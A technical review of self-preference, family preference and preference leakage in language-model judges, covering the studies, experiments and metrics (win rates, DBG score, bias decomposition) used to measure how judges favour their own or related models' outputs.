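# Self-preference bias and preference leakage in language-model judges

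## Language-model judges and how they can be related to what they score

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of language models. Developers rely on judges because many chatbot tasks, such as writing a letter or an explanation, have no single correct answer that a program could check, and because human raters are slow and expensive. But a judge often shares a developer or training data with the models it scores. Researchers have therefore asked whether a judge favours its own answers, those of other models in the same developer's series, and those of models that learned to imitate it. If so, some of the progress reported in papers comes from the choice of judge.

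### From verdict to win rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that many later studies of language-model judges follow. The judge receives a user's question and two answers, marked A and B, without the names of the models that wrote them. A fixed prompt includes instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie, which a script collects. Zheng and colleagues also had judges score single answers from 1 to 10. This requires fewer judgments when many models compete, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it can miss small differences between two answers.

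Judges often change their verdict when the order of the same two answers is swapped, so the usual remedy is to ask for a verdict in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when an answer comes out ahead in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also count a win when an answer comes out ahead in one order and ties in the other.

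The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's output to its opponent's. Suppose a model faces an opponent on 100 questions, winning 48, losing 30 and tying 22. Its win rate is 48% if ties count as nothing, 59% if each counts as half a win, and about 62% if ties are excluded. The win rate also depends on the opponent. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from users of the public voting site Chatbot Arena, uses the same opponent for every model. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a setup in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answer with one from a different version of GPT-4.

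Developers want to know which answer people prefer, but they use language-model judges in place of human raters, largely because of cost. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a judge as "orders of magnitude cheaper" than a human annotator. The evidence that judges can replace human raters comes from studies of how often the two agree. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

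Within those averages, agreement between GPT-4 and human raters ranged from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. This matters for measuring progress because a new training method is often a modest change to an existing model, which puts the comparison nearer the 70% end. Random errors would largely cancel over many questions, but errors that consistently favour one model would not, and a judge related to one of the models could plausibly make such errors.

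### Teachers, critics and evaluators

Judges also help to train models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic evaluation and learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging. A rough description of three training methods will show where a judge can be used. In each, the model being trained is called the policy, a term that also covers a finished model being evaluated.

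Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by adjusting its weights so that each word of an example becomes more probable given the question and the words before it. People may write the examples, but very often a stronger model does, and the trained model then picks up the stronger model's tone, layout and habits along with its facts.

Preference optimization instead trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a baseline to keep the trained model from drifting too far, and it needs no separate reward model.

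Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is preference-based training in which a model, instead of a person, chooses the better answer. In the classic setup, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also use the same choices directly in DPO.

A strong model can thus have three roles in the development of a weaker one. As a teacher, it writes the answers that the weaker model, its student, learns to imitate. As a critic, it gives verdicts that serve as a training signal. As an evaluator, it gives the verdicts that researchers report as the result. The reported gain is the rise in the evaluator's score that researchers attribute to their training method. One model can fill all three roles, and researchers have an ordinary reason to use it that way, since they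 want the best available model for each role and that tends to be the same model at any given time.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, built a clean example using models from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answer 30,000 prompts. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of Mistral-7B, a small model, on these answers, and trained a second copy in the same way on answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o then compared the answers of the two fine-tuned models. They started from the pre-trained version of Mistral-7B because the instruction-tuned version might already have learned from another large model's answers.

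### Three relations and three biases

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a teacher and a judge can be related. They can be the same model, as in the example, where GPT-4o is both. One can inherit from the other, meaning that a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which share a developer and probably much of their design and training data. An evaluator can be related in the same ways to the policy itself or to the critic that guided the policy's training. Judge overlap is the general name for any of these relations.

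These relationships may lead to three biases. Self-preference is a judge favouring its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Family preference is a judge favouring the outputs of other models in its developer's series more than their quality warrants. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separate it from self-preference in *Who Judges Matters* by using a panel in which no judge scores its own text. Preference leakage is a judge favouring a student because the student's teacher is the judge or a related model. Li and colleagues define it formally and provide a score to measure it.

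| Judge | Who wrote the answer | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Self-preference |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Family preference |
| GPT-4o | Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preference leakage (same model) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preference leakage (same family) |
| GPT-4o | A second Mistral-7B, trained on the first student's answers | Preference leakage (inheritance) |

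Leakage is the hardest of these relationships to notice from outside. Anyone can see when GPT-4o is scoring its own output, but outsiders can tell that a Mistral model learned its style of answering from GPT-4o only if the developer discloses the training data, and most do not. A shared critic, where the judge also scored the model's outputs during training, is even harder to detect because thousands of the judge's verdicts have shaped the model, yet it may never have seen any text the judge wrote.

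A judge's overlap with the answers it scores biases a comparison when one answer overlaps more than the other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 both to write and to judge answers from several configurations of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. It argues that self-preference favours neither answer in a pair because GPT-5.1 wrote both. That seems roughly right, though one configuration could still leave the wording closer to GPT-5.1's natural style than another. Tests of training methods usually lack this protection. When GPT-4o compares its Mistral student with the untrained model that the student started from, only the student has absorbed GPT-4o's habits, so any preference for those habits adds to the reported gain.

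### Preferring one's own answers is not yet a bias

A judge shows one of these biases only if it favours an answer more than the answer's quality warrants, and most of the difficulty in this field is in establishing this. A strong model that always picks its own answer over a weak model's may be right. To call the preference a bias, one needs a reference verdict, meaning a result taken as correct when checking the judge. This can be a program's test result, a human label or a vote of other judges. Chen and colleagues use questions with verifiable answers to separate legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind.

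How often a judge prefers its own answers can differ greatly from how biased it is toward them, as a recent medical experiment shows. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus 5 first by a wide margin. The study's main measure of bias holds the answer fixed and subtracts the rank its own author gives it from the average rank the other seven judges give it. On that measure, Opus 5 favoured itself by 0.97 places out of a possible seven. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, placed its own answer above a competitor's in only 18.8% of comparisons,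 yet still ranked it 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. Win rates alone would have greatly overstated Opus 5's bias and missed Qwen's.

Position bias and length bias can both be mistaken for self-preference if an experiment does not control for them. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt. Awuni and colleagues, using a panel of open-weight models from 2024, found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. A judge with length bias favours longer answers whatever their quality, so if it also writes long answers, it will seem to favour its own when it would favour any long answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found length bias strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones. However, Ansari and colleagues, whose panel includes frontier judges, found that a doubling of length was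 associated with a rank 1.31 places better, though longer medical answers may also be more complete.

### The 2023 measurement and what followed

The first well-known figures for self-preference come from the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues computed each model's win rate from human votes and from a judge's verdicts, then compared the two. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher with itself as judge than with human raters. The win rate of Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was 25% higher with itself as judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

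Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that these numbers prove a bias, though people have often cited them as proof. They noted that the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Citing limited data and small differences, they wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias", their term for self-preference. They added that a better test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. The design was sound in using human votes as a reference verdict, but having only six models and 80 questions limited what it could show.

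*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) studies the same question with a far larger set of human votes, from 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues. In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5's response lists blue jeans, blueberries and so on, while GPT-4's begins with a disclaimer that it cannot see the objects around the user and then gives a similar list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4, as the judge, chose its own.

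Their measure is the rate at which a judge agrees with the human voter when the voter preferred the judge's own answer, minus the rate when the voter preferred the other model's answer. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when the voter preferred its answer, and in 118 of 278 (42.5%) when the voter preferred the other model's. The gap of 0.52 was the largest among the eight judges they tested. Three of the weaker models scored below zero, meaning that they undervalued their own answers.

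The gap is suggestive but weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 won so many of the human votes. Suppose that a tenth of all votes, at random, go against the answer most people would prefer. Two voters would then agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% that Zheng and colleagues found among their raters. Many of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be these random votes, and a judge that always chose the answer most people would prefer would show a gap of about 0.78, larger than GPT-4's. The calculation is rough, since real voters err more on close calls than on easy ones, but it shows that noise in the reference verdicts can make an accurate judge look biased toward its own answers when those answers are good.

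Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing judges on the same answer. Across their eight models, the average self-preference was 1.22 places. It was positive for every judge and highest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. Their reference verdict is a vote of other models, and the physicians' check of the answers was incomplete, so any one judge might be right about its own answer and the other models wrong. But this cannot be true of all eight judges, because every ranking assigns the same eight places. If each model had ranked its own answer correctly, the others could not have ranked all eight answers too low.

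A different experiment with models from the same year found little self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a common pool of 200, then score one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. These judges saw none of the models' own writing, whereas the medical judges read full answers in each model's own prose.

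## Do judges recognise their own text or prefer familiar text?

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for self-preference. The self-recognition explanation holds that a judge identifies an answer as its own and scores it higher for that reason. The familiarity explanation holds that a judge scores text higher when it resembles what the judge would have written, whoever wrote it. Both predict that a judge favours its own answers, but they differ on how far the bias should extend to answers from models in the same family or models trained on the judge's outputs.

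### Recognition in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested the self-recognition explanation on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each summarised 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain a human-written summary of every article. The models wrote one sentence of no more than 30 words for each XSUM article and three or four short highlights for each CNN/DailyMail article. Panickssery and colleagues standardised the punctuation and initial capitals in the models' summaries to match the human ones.

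In the pairwise test, a model sees an article and two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asks which summary the model wrote, another asks which it prefers, and the model answers "1" or "2". Panickssery and colleagues took the probability the model gave to the answer for its own summary, relative to the other answer, and averaged it over both orders. This gives a recognition score and a preference score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as chance. The averaging matters because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. In the single-item test, the model sees one summary and either answers yes or no when asked if it wrote it, or rates it from 1 to 5.

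Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4 had a recognition score of 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail. The paper's headline figure for GPT-4 is 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. Recognition was much weaker when the models were given only one summary. GPT-4's average confidence that it had written a summary was below 0.2 for every source, including itself, while GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's averages were above 0.7 for every source.

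GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, with scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. To see whether quality could explain this, Panickssery and colleagues paid 20 raters for 900 pairwise judgments. The raters preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's preference was out of proportion to the quality of its summaries. The comparison is loose because GPT-4's scores include pairs with human-written summaries, which the raters did not see, and because random disagreement between raters pulls their percentages towards 50%. The next section covers a 2026 re-test of the summary data that examines this problem.

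### Fine-tuning a judge to recognise itself

Of the three models, GPT-4 recognised and preferred its own text most, but a pattern across so few models could have many causes. Panickssery and colleagues therefore changed recognition directly by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They trained each model on pairs of summaries from 500 articles to answer with the number of its own summary, and kept the other 500 articles for testing. Each run used one dataset for training and both for testing. In further runs, they trained the models on questions unrelated to authorship: which summary is longer, which has more vowels and which is more readable by a standard formula. They also trained models to answer "1" every time or to answer at random.

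The results for GPT-3.5 include large movements in both directions.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own text, XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Own text, CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Longer summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
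| More vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| More readable, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

Across the runs, preference rose almost linearly with recognition, including on the dataset that the training had not used. The two measures were also correlated within a model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that it wrote its summary and its confidence in preferring it had a rank correlation of 0.41 across individual pairs of XSUM summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1.

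The evidence from Llama 2 is much less clear, so the case for a causal link rests mostly on GPT-3.5. The paper's main findings list recognition above 90% for both models after fine-tuning, but its detailed results show Llama 2 scoring only 0.454 on XSUM and 0.592 on CNN/DailyMail after training on the same dataset. A model that ignores the summaries should score 0.5 when both orders count equally, yet one Llama 2 run trained to answer "1" every time has a recognition score of 0.949.

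### What the controls establish

Fine-tuned models might prefer their own summaries more because fine-tuning made those summaries better. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues had judges compare summaries written before and after fine-tuning. Excluding runs in which the fine-tuned model's writing broke down, the average preference for the newer summaries was 0.46, slightly below even, so better writing does not explain the rise in preference.

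Panickssery and colleagues also saw support for their view in the runs on length, vowels and readability, which fell on the same line as the recognition runs. But these runs have another possible explanation. When GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, its recognition score fell to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188, although the training had nothing to do with authorship. Probably GPT-3.5 kept picking the longer summary whatever the prompt asked, and its own was usually the shorter one, which would lower both scores. Recognition training could similarly raise both scores by teaching the model to pick its own summary in answer to any question with two options.

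The 1-to-5 ratings help test whether the training only taught GPT-3.5 a habit of picking one of two options, because they use a different prompt and show the model one summary at a time. Panickssery and colleagues converted them to the same 0-to-1 scale. After GPT-3.5 was trained to recognise its own XSUM summaries, its preference for them over human summaries rose from 0.528 to 0.753 on this measure. Against Llama 2 it rose from 0.503 to 0.581, and against GPT-4 from 0.496 to 0.527. So the training did more than teach that habit, but preference rose mostly against human text. Judges in model development mostly compare models with other models, where the change was small.

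More control tasks would not settle the question, as Panickssery and colleagues argued in an early version of the paper. If a judge recognises its own text by its wordiness, training it to notice wordiness would raise both recognition and preference. That result would not be evidence against recognition as the cause, because the judge uses wordiness to recognise its text. They thought a full test would need tools for examining a model's internal workings. Ackerman and colleagues later supplied part of this. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), they found a direction in the internal activations of a Llama 3 model that they could adjust to make the model claim or disclaim authorship. Adjusting that direction while the model judges quality would be a more direct test than fine-tuning.

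Panickssery and colleagues also suggested rewording a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested this by replacing two words with synonyms. Recognition fell significantly, and judges became less likely to choose their own answer when it was objectively the worse one. This result fits both the recognition and familiarity explanations, since a model usually assigns a lower probability to the synonym than to the word it chose.

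### Recognition or a guess about quality

Studies of newer models disagree on whether they recognise their own text. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. When the models were asked whether they had written a text, their average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, below the 90% a model could reach by always answering no. When they were asked to choose the author from a list of the ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good text with those families.

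A model asked which text it wrote may pick the one it thinks is best. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that models chose the answer they perceived as best, regardless of its source. If this is right, part of the link between recognition and preference arises because judges say they wrote the texts they like.

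St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested 13 to 21 models, depending on the condition, on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. As in the news-summary experiment, models generally recognised their own text better when they had two texts to compare than when they had one. The researchers also asked, in almost the same words, which text was better, and in pairwise tests the models gave nearly the same answers to both questions. Depending on the type of text, differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

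Some real recognition remains after allowing for this. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would do against an opponent with the same human-vote rating on Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. In the pairwise test, with both texts in the user's message, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance, 17 of them by more than the statistical uncertainty.

St. Amand and colleagues then repeated and extended the fine-tuning experiment. They trained some models to recognise their own text and others to identify a different model's text as their own. Each model then ranked answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses language-model judges. In the pairwise setup closest to judging, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher after it was trained to recognise them. When it was trained instead to identify a 30-billion-parameter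 Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. The Qwen model showed smaller shifts, of 0.45 places for its own text and 0.33 for that of a larger GPT-OSS model it had been trained to identify as its own. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower after most of its training runs.

This is better causal evidence than the 2024 experiment because the judge's preference shifted towards whichever text it had learned to claim as its own. It doesn't show whether the judge favours Qwen's text because it takes the text to be its own or because training rewarded it for picking out that style. Training the judge to make the same choices in answer to a question unrelated to authorship would separate these explanations. Self-preference may also have a different cause in judges without this training.

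### Perplexity and familiar text

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text. A model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on everything before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model writes by picking tokens it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity when measured with that model.

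Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour low-perplexity text in general, and favour their own text only because it tends to have low perplexity. They measure bias as how much more often a judge agrees with voters who preferred its own answer than with voters who preferred the other one. The metric adapts equal opportunity, a fairness test for classifiers.

In a hypothetical set of 200 comparisons between a judge's answers and those of other models, voters prefer the judge's answer in 150, and the judge agrees in 120 of these, or 80%. Voters prefer the other answer in the remaining 50, and the judge agrees in 30, or 60%. The bias is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A simpler measure leaves out the votes and subtracts how often the judge picks the other answer from how often it picks its own. The judge picks its own answer in 140 of the 200 comparisons, so this measure gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which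 is twice as high because voters often prefer the judge's answers. For GPT-4, the simpler measure was 0.749, and the metric that uses the votes was 0.520.

To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of Chatbot Arena answers by the difference in perplexity between them. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first answer. People also tended to prefer text with lower perplexity, so a judge counts as biased only if its preference is stronger than theirs. Four of the six judges showed this bias: two versions of Vicuna, Koala and an Open Assistant model, all open-weight models from 2023. Perplexity also affected the choices of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models more than it affected people's.

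Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the four judges picked the lower-perplexity answer about equally often in both groups. Authorship seemed to have no effect beyond that of perplexity.

The evidence that judges prefer familiar text has two weak points. OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on the judge with the largest bias. The Open Assistant model also fits the explanation badly. It favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and it assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers. Yet its bias score was slightly negative, so something else must have offset the advantage of familiarity.

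A test on newer judges suggests that perplexity is only part of the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares each of nine open-weight judges' own outputs with others of similar perplexity. It measures self-preference with a ratio that equals 1 when there is none. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one. On the programming benchmark, it reached 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own and was lower for the rest. This favours the recognition explanation, though a judge that identifies whatever it rates highly as its own would produce a similar pattern.

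### Telling the judge who wrote it

Researchers can also give a judge a true or false label for who wrote a text, without changing the text itself. Perplexity then cannot explain a difference in score, because the judge reads the same words. Panickssery and colleagues did this by adding a model's name after each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. Because the labels named the models, GPT-4 may have been responding to the reputation of the name "GPT-4".

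Chae and colleagues avoided this with labels that read only "your own selection" or "another language model". Their ten judges, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already scored one another's choices of story elements without labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge's average unlabelled scores for the two differed by at most 0.25 points on the seven-point scale. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times under each label, for a total of 4,800 evaluations across all judges.

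| Who made the selection | Label "your own selection" | Label "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true. The increase was 0.57 for how well the elements depend on one another, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for whether the story is worth telling and 0.29 for coherence. Actual authorship made a difference of 0.02 points, which mainly confirms that the matching worked, because Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs that each judge already scored alike.

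All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's. The gap ranged from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Compared with their scores without a label, six judges gave higher scores under the self-label and lower scores under the other-model label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points under the self-label and barely changed them under the other-model label. GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores under the self-label but lowered them by 0.34 points under the other-model label.

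Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on 90 research proposals by the same ten models, after a model outside the panel had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Relative to the scale, the effect on full text was smaller than in the original experiment.

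Telling a judge who wrote an answer is therefore enough to change its verdict, which the self-recognition explanation requires and familiarity cannot account for. But in ordinary evaluation the judge isn't told and would have to infer authorship from the text, and the recognition tests give reason to doubt that it often does. The label effect matters most in systems designed to reveal authorship, such as those where the prompt asks a model to review a draft and describes it as the model's own.

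Chae and colleagues also cite their unlabelled experiment, in which self-preference disappeared after adjustment, as evidence against the familiarity explanation. They reason that each judge's own characteristic choices should have been familiar to it. This argument seems weak, because the judges read pre-written sentences in shuffled order, and a judge can tend to choose a sentence without assigning its words a higher probability.

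### Relatives and students

The two explanations lead to different predictions about text from models related to the judge. If the bias depends on the judge recognising its own text, it should be strongest for that text, weaker for text from a sibling by the same developer, which the judge might sometimes mistake for its own, and weaker still for text from a student built on another company's model. Replacing the judge with a sibling of the policy would then remove much of the bias.

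Text from related models should also be familiar to a judge. Two models with similar training data give high probabilities to similar wording, so each should predict the other's text fairly well. A student model should also benefit when its teacher is the judge, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answers. The student's familiarity to the judge, however, depends on the probability that the teacher gives to the student's answers. The two probabilities converge as the student comes to write like its teacher, but a small student also makes mistakes to which its teacher gives low probability. Familiarity therefore predicts a bias towards students that grows as they imitate their teachers better, whether or not the judge can tell where the text came from.

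Later sections report evidence on both predictions. Judges fail to recognise text written by their own student models, and accounting for the probability each judge assigns to a text reduces family preference by 61% in a panel of judges.

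## Self-preference tested against known correct answers

It is easiest to tell whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer when a program can mark the answers. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used three such sets of questions: MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge; and MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests. Their eleven main judges were open-weight models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. Using the same opponents makes the judges comparable, since a judge that faced only weak opponents would rightly prefer its own answers more often.

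### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues look at questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct. They count a judge's vote for its own answer as legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong. The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself that are legitimate. The harmful self-preference propensity is how often the judge votes for itself when its own answer is wrong.

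Stronger models voted for themselves more often, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 between task accuracy and self-preference rate on the three datasets. Most of these votes went to correct answers, including 96.6% of the largest Qwen model's votes for itself on MATH500. But when this model's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it voted for itself 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. This rate was higher in stronger models on both datasets, but the pattern was weaker on MBPP+.

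A judge that always voted for itself without reading the answers could produce percentages similar to Qwen2.5-72B's on MATH500. If its own answer were the correct one on 95 of the 100 questions where only one answer is right, its legitimate ratio would be 95% and its harmful propensity 100%. The same possibility also weakens the study's finding that models with better answers are better judges. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured judging accuracy on pairs that included the judge's own answer, so a judge that always voted for itself would become more accurate as its answers improved.

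### A reference verdict for open-ended answers

For questions without a single correct answer, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the verdicts of outside judges as the reference. Its DBG score is named after the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. In its simplest form, the score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the outside judges give those same answers.

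The derivation assumes that a judge scores an answer by its quality plus a bias, which is zero for other models' answers. Let δ be the quality of the judge's answer minus that of the opponent's, and let b be the judge's bias towards itself. An unbiased judge prefers the first answer with probability σ(δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The biased judge prefers it with probability σ(δ + b). The DBG score is then the average over all questions of

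σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The same bias has less effect on the score when one answer is much better than the other. With b = 0.5 and two equally good answers, the difference is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. With δ = 3, it is 0.971 − 0.953, or about 0.02. A low DBG score can therefore result from either a fair judge or a large difference in quality between the answers.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues tested judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families against the majority verdict of three models from other families, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They sampled 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering general instructions (AlpacaEval), German-to-English translation, and truthfulness. On AlpacaEval, the three outside judges gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, so it slightly undervalued them, although comparing its figure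 with an even split would have suggested self-preference.

The reference verdicts are reasonable but noisy. On 100 AlpacaEval questions, human annotators gave Llama-3.1-70B a 63% win rate over Llama-3.1-8B, while the outside judges gave it 66%. The annotators and judges agreed on the better answer for 74 of the questions.

Small judges had by far the highest DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 41.7 percentage points and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference and make better judges. This is compatible with Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models show more harmful self-preference, because a weak model has many more bad answers of its own to misjudge, even if it votes for a smaller share of them.

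### Separating the two kinds of error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into two terms that make this relationship explicit. They ask the judge to choose between its own answer and an opponent's, and record the probability it gives to a vote for itself. Four quantities describe the result:

- SP is the average probability of a vote for itself over all comparisons.
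- Acc is the share of comparisons in which its own answer is better according to the reference verdict.
- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability of a vote for itself when its own answer is better.
- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the same average when its own answer is worse.

Bias is the judge's average vote for itself minus the share of comparisons it deserved to win, so Bias = SP − Acc. The judge's answer is better in a share Acc of comparisons and worse in the rest, which gives

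SP = Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP.

Subtracting Acc from both sides and collecting the terms that contain it gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP).

The first term is the credit the judge gives its own worse answers, and the second is the credit it withholds from its own better ones. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons (Acc = 0.6), and the judge gives its worse answers an average probability of 0.4 and its better answers 0.9. The bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, so the judge gives itself a win rate of 70% when the correct rate is 60%.

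The formula can also make a judge with no preference for itself appear biased. A judge that guesses at random has an ILSP and LSP of 0.5. If its answers are better in only 8% of comparisons, the formula gives it a bias of 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.42, about the same as the DBG score of the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. It would overrate the answers of any equally weak model by the same amount. Known correct answers show when a judge is wrong, but identifying self-preference also requires checking whether the judge would make the same mistake about another model's answer.

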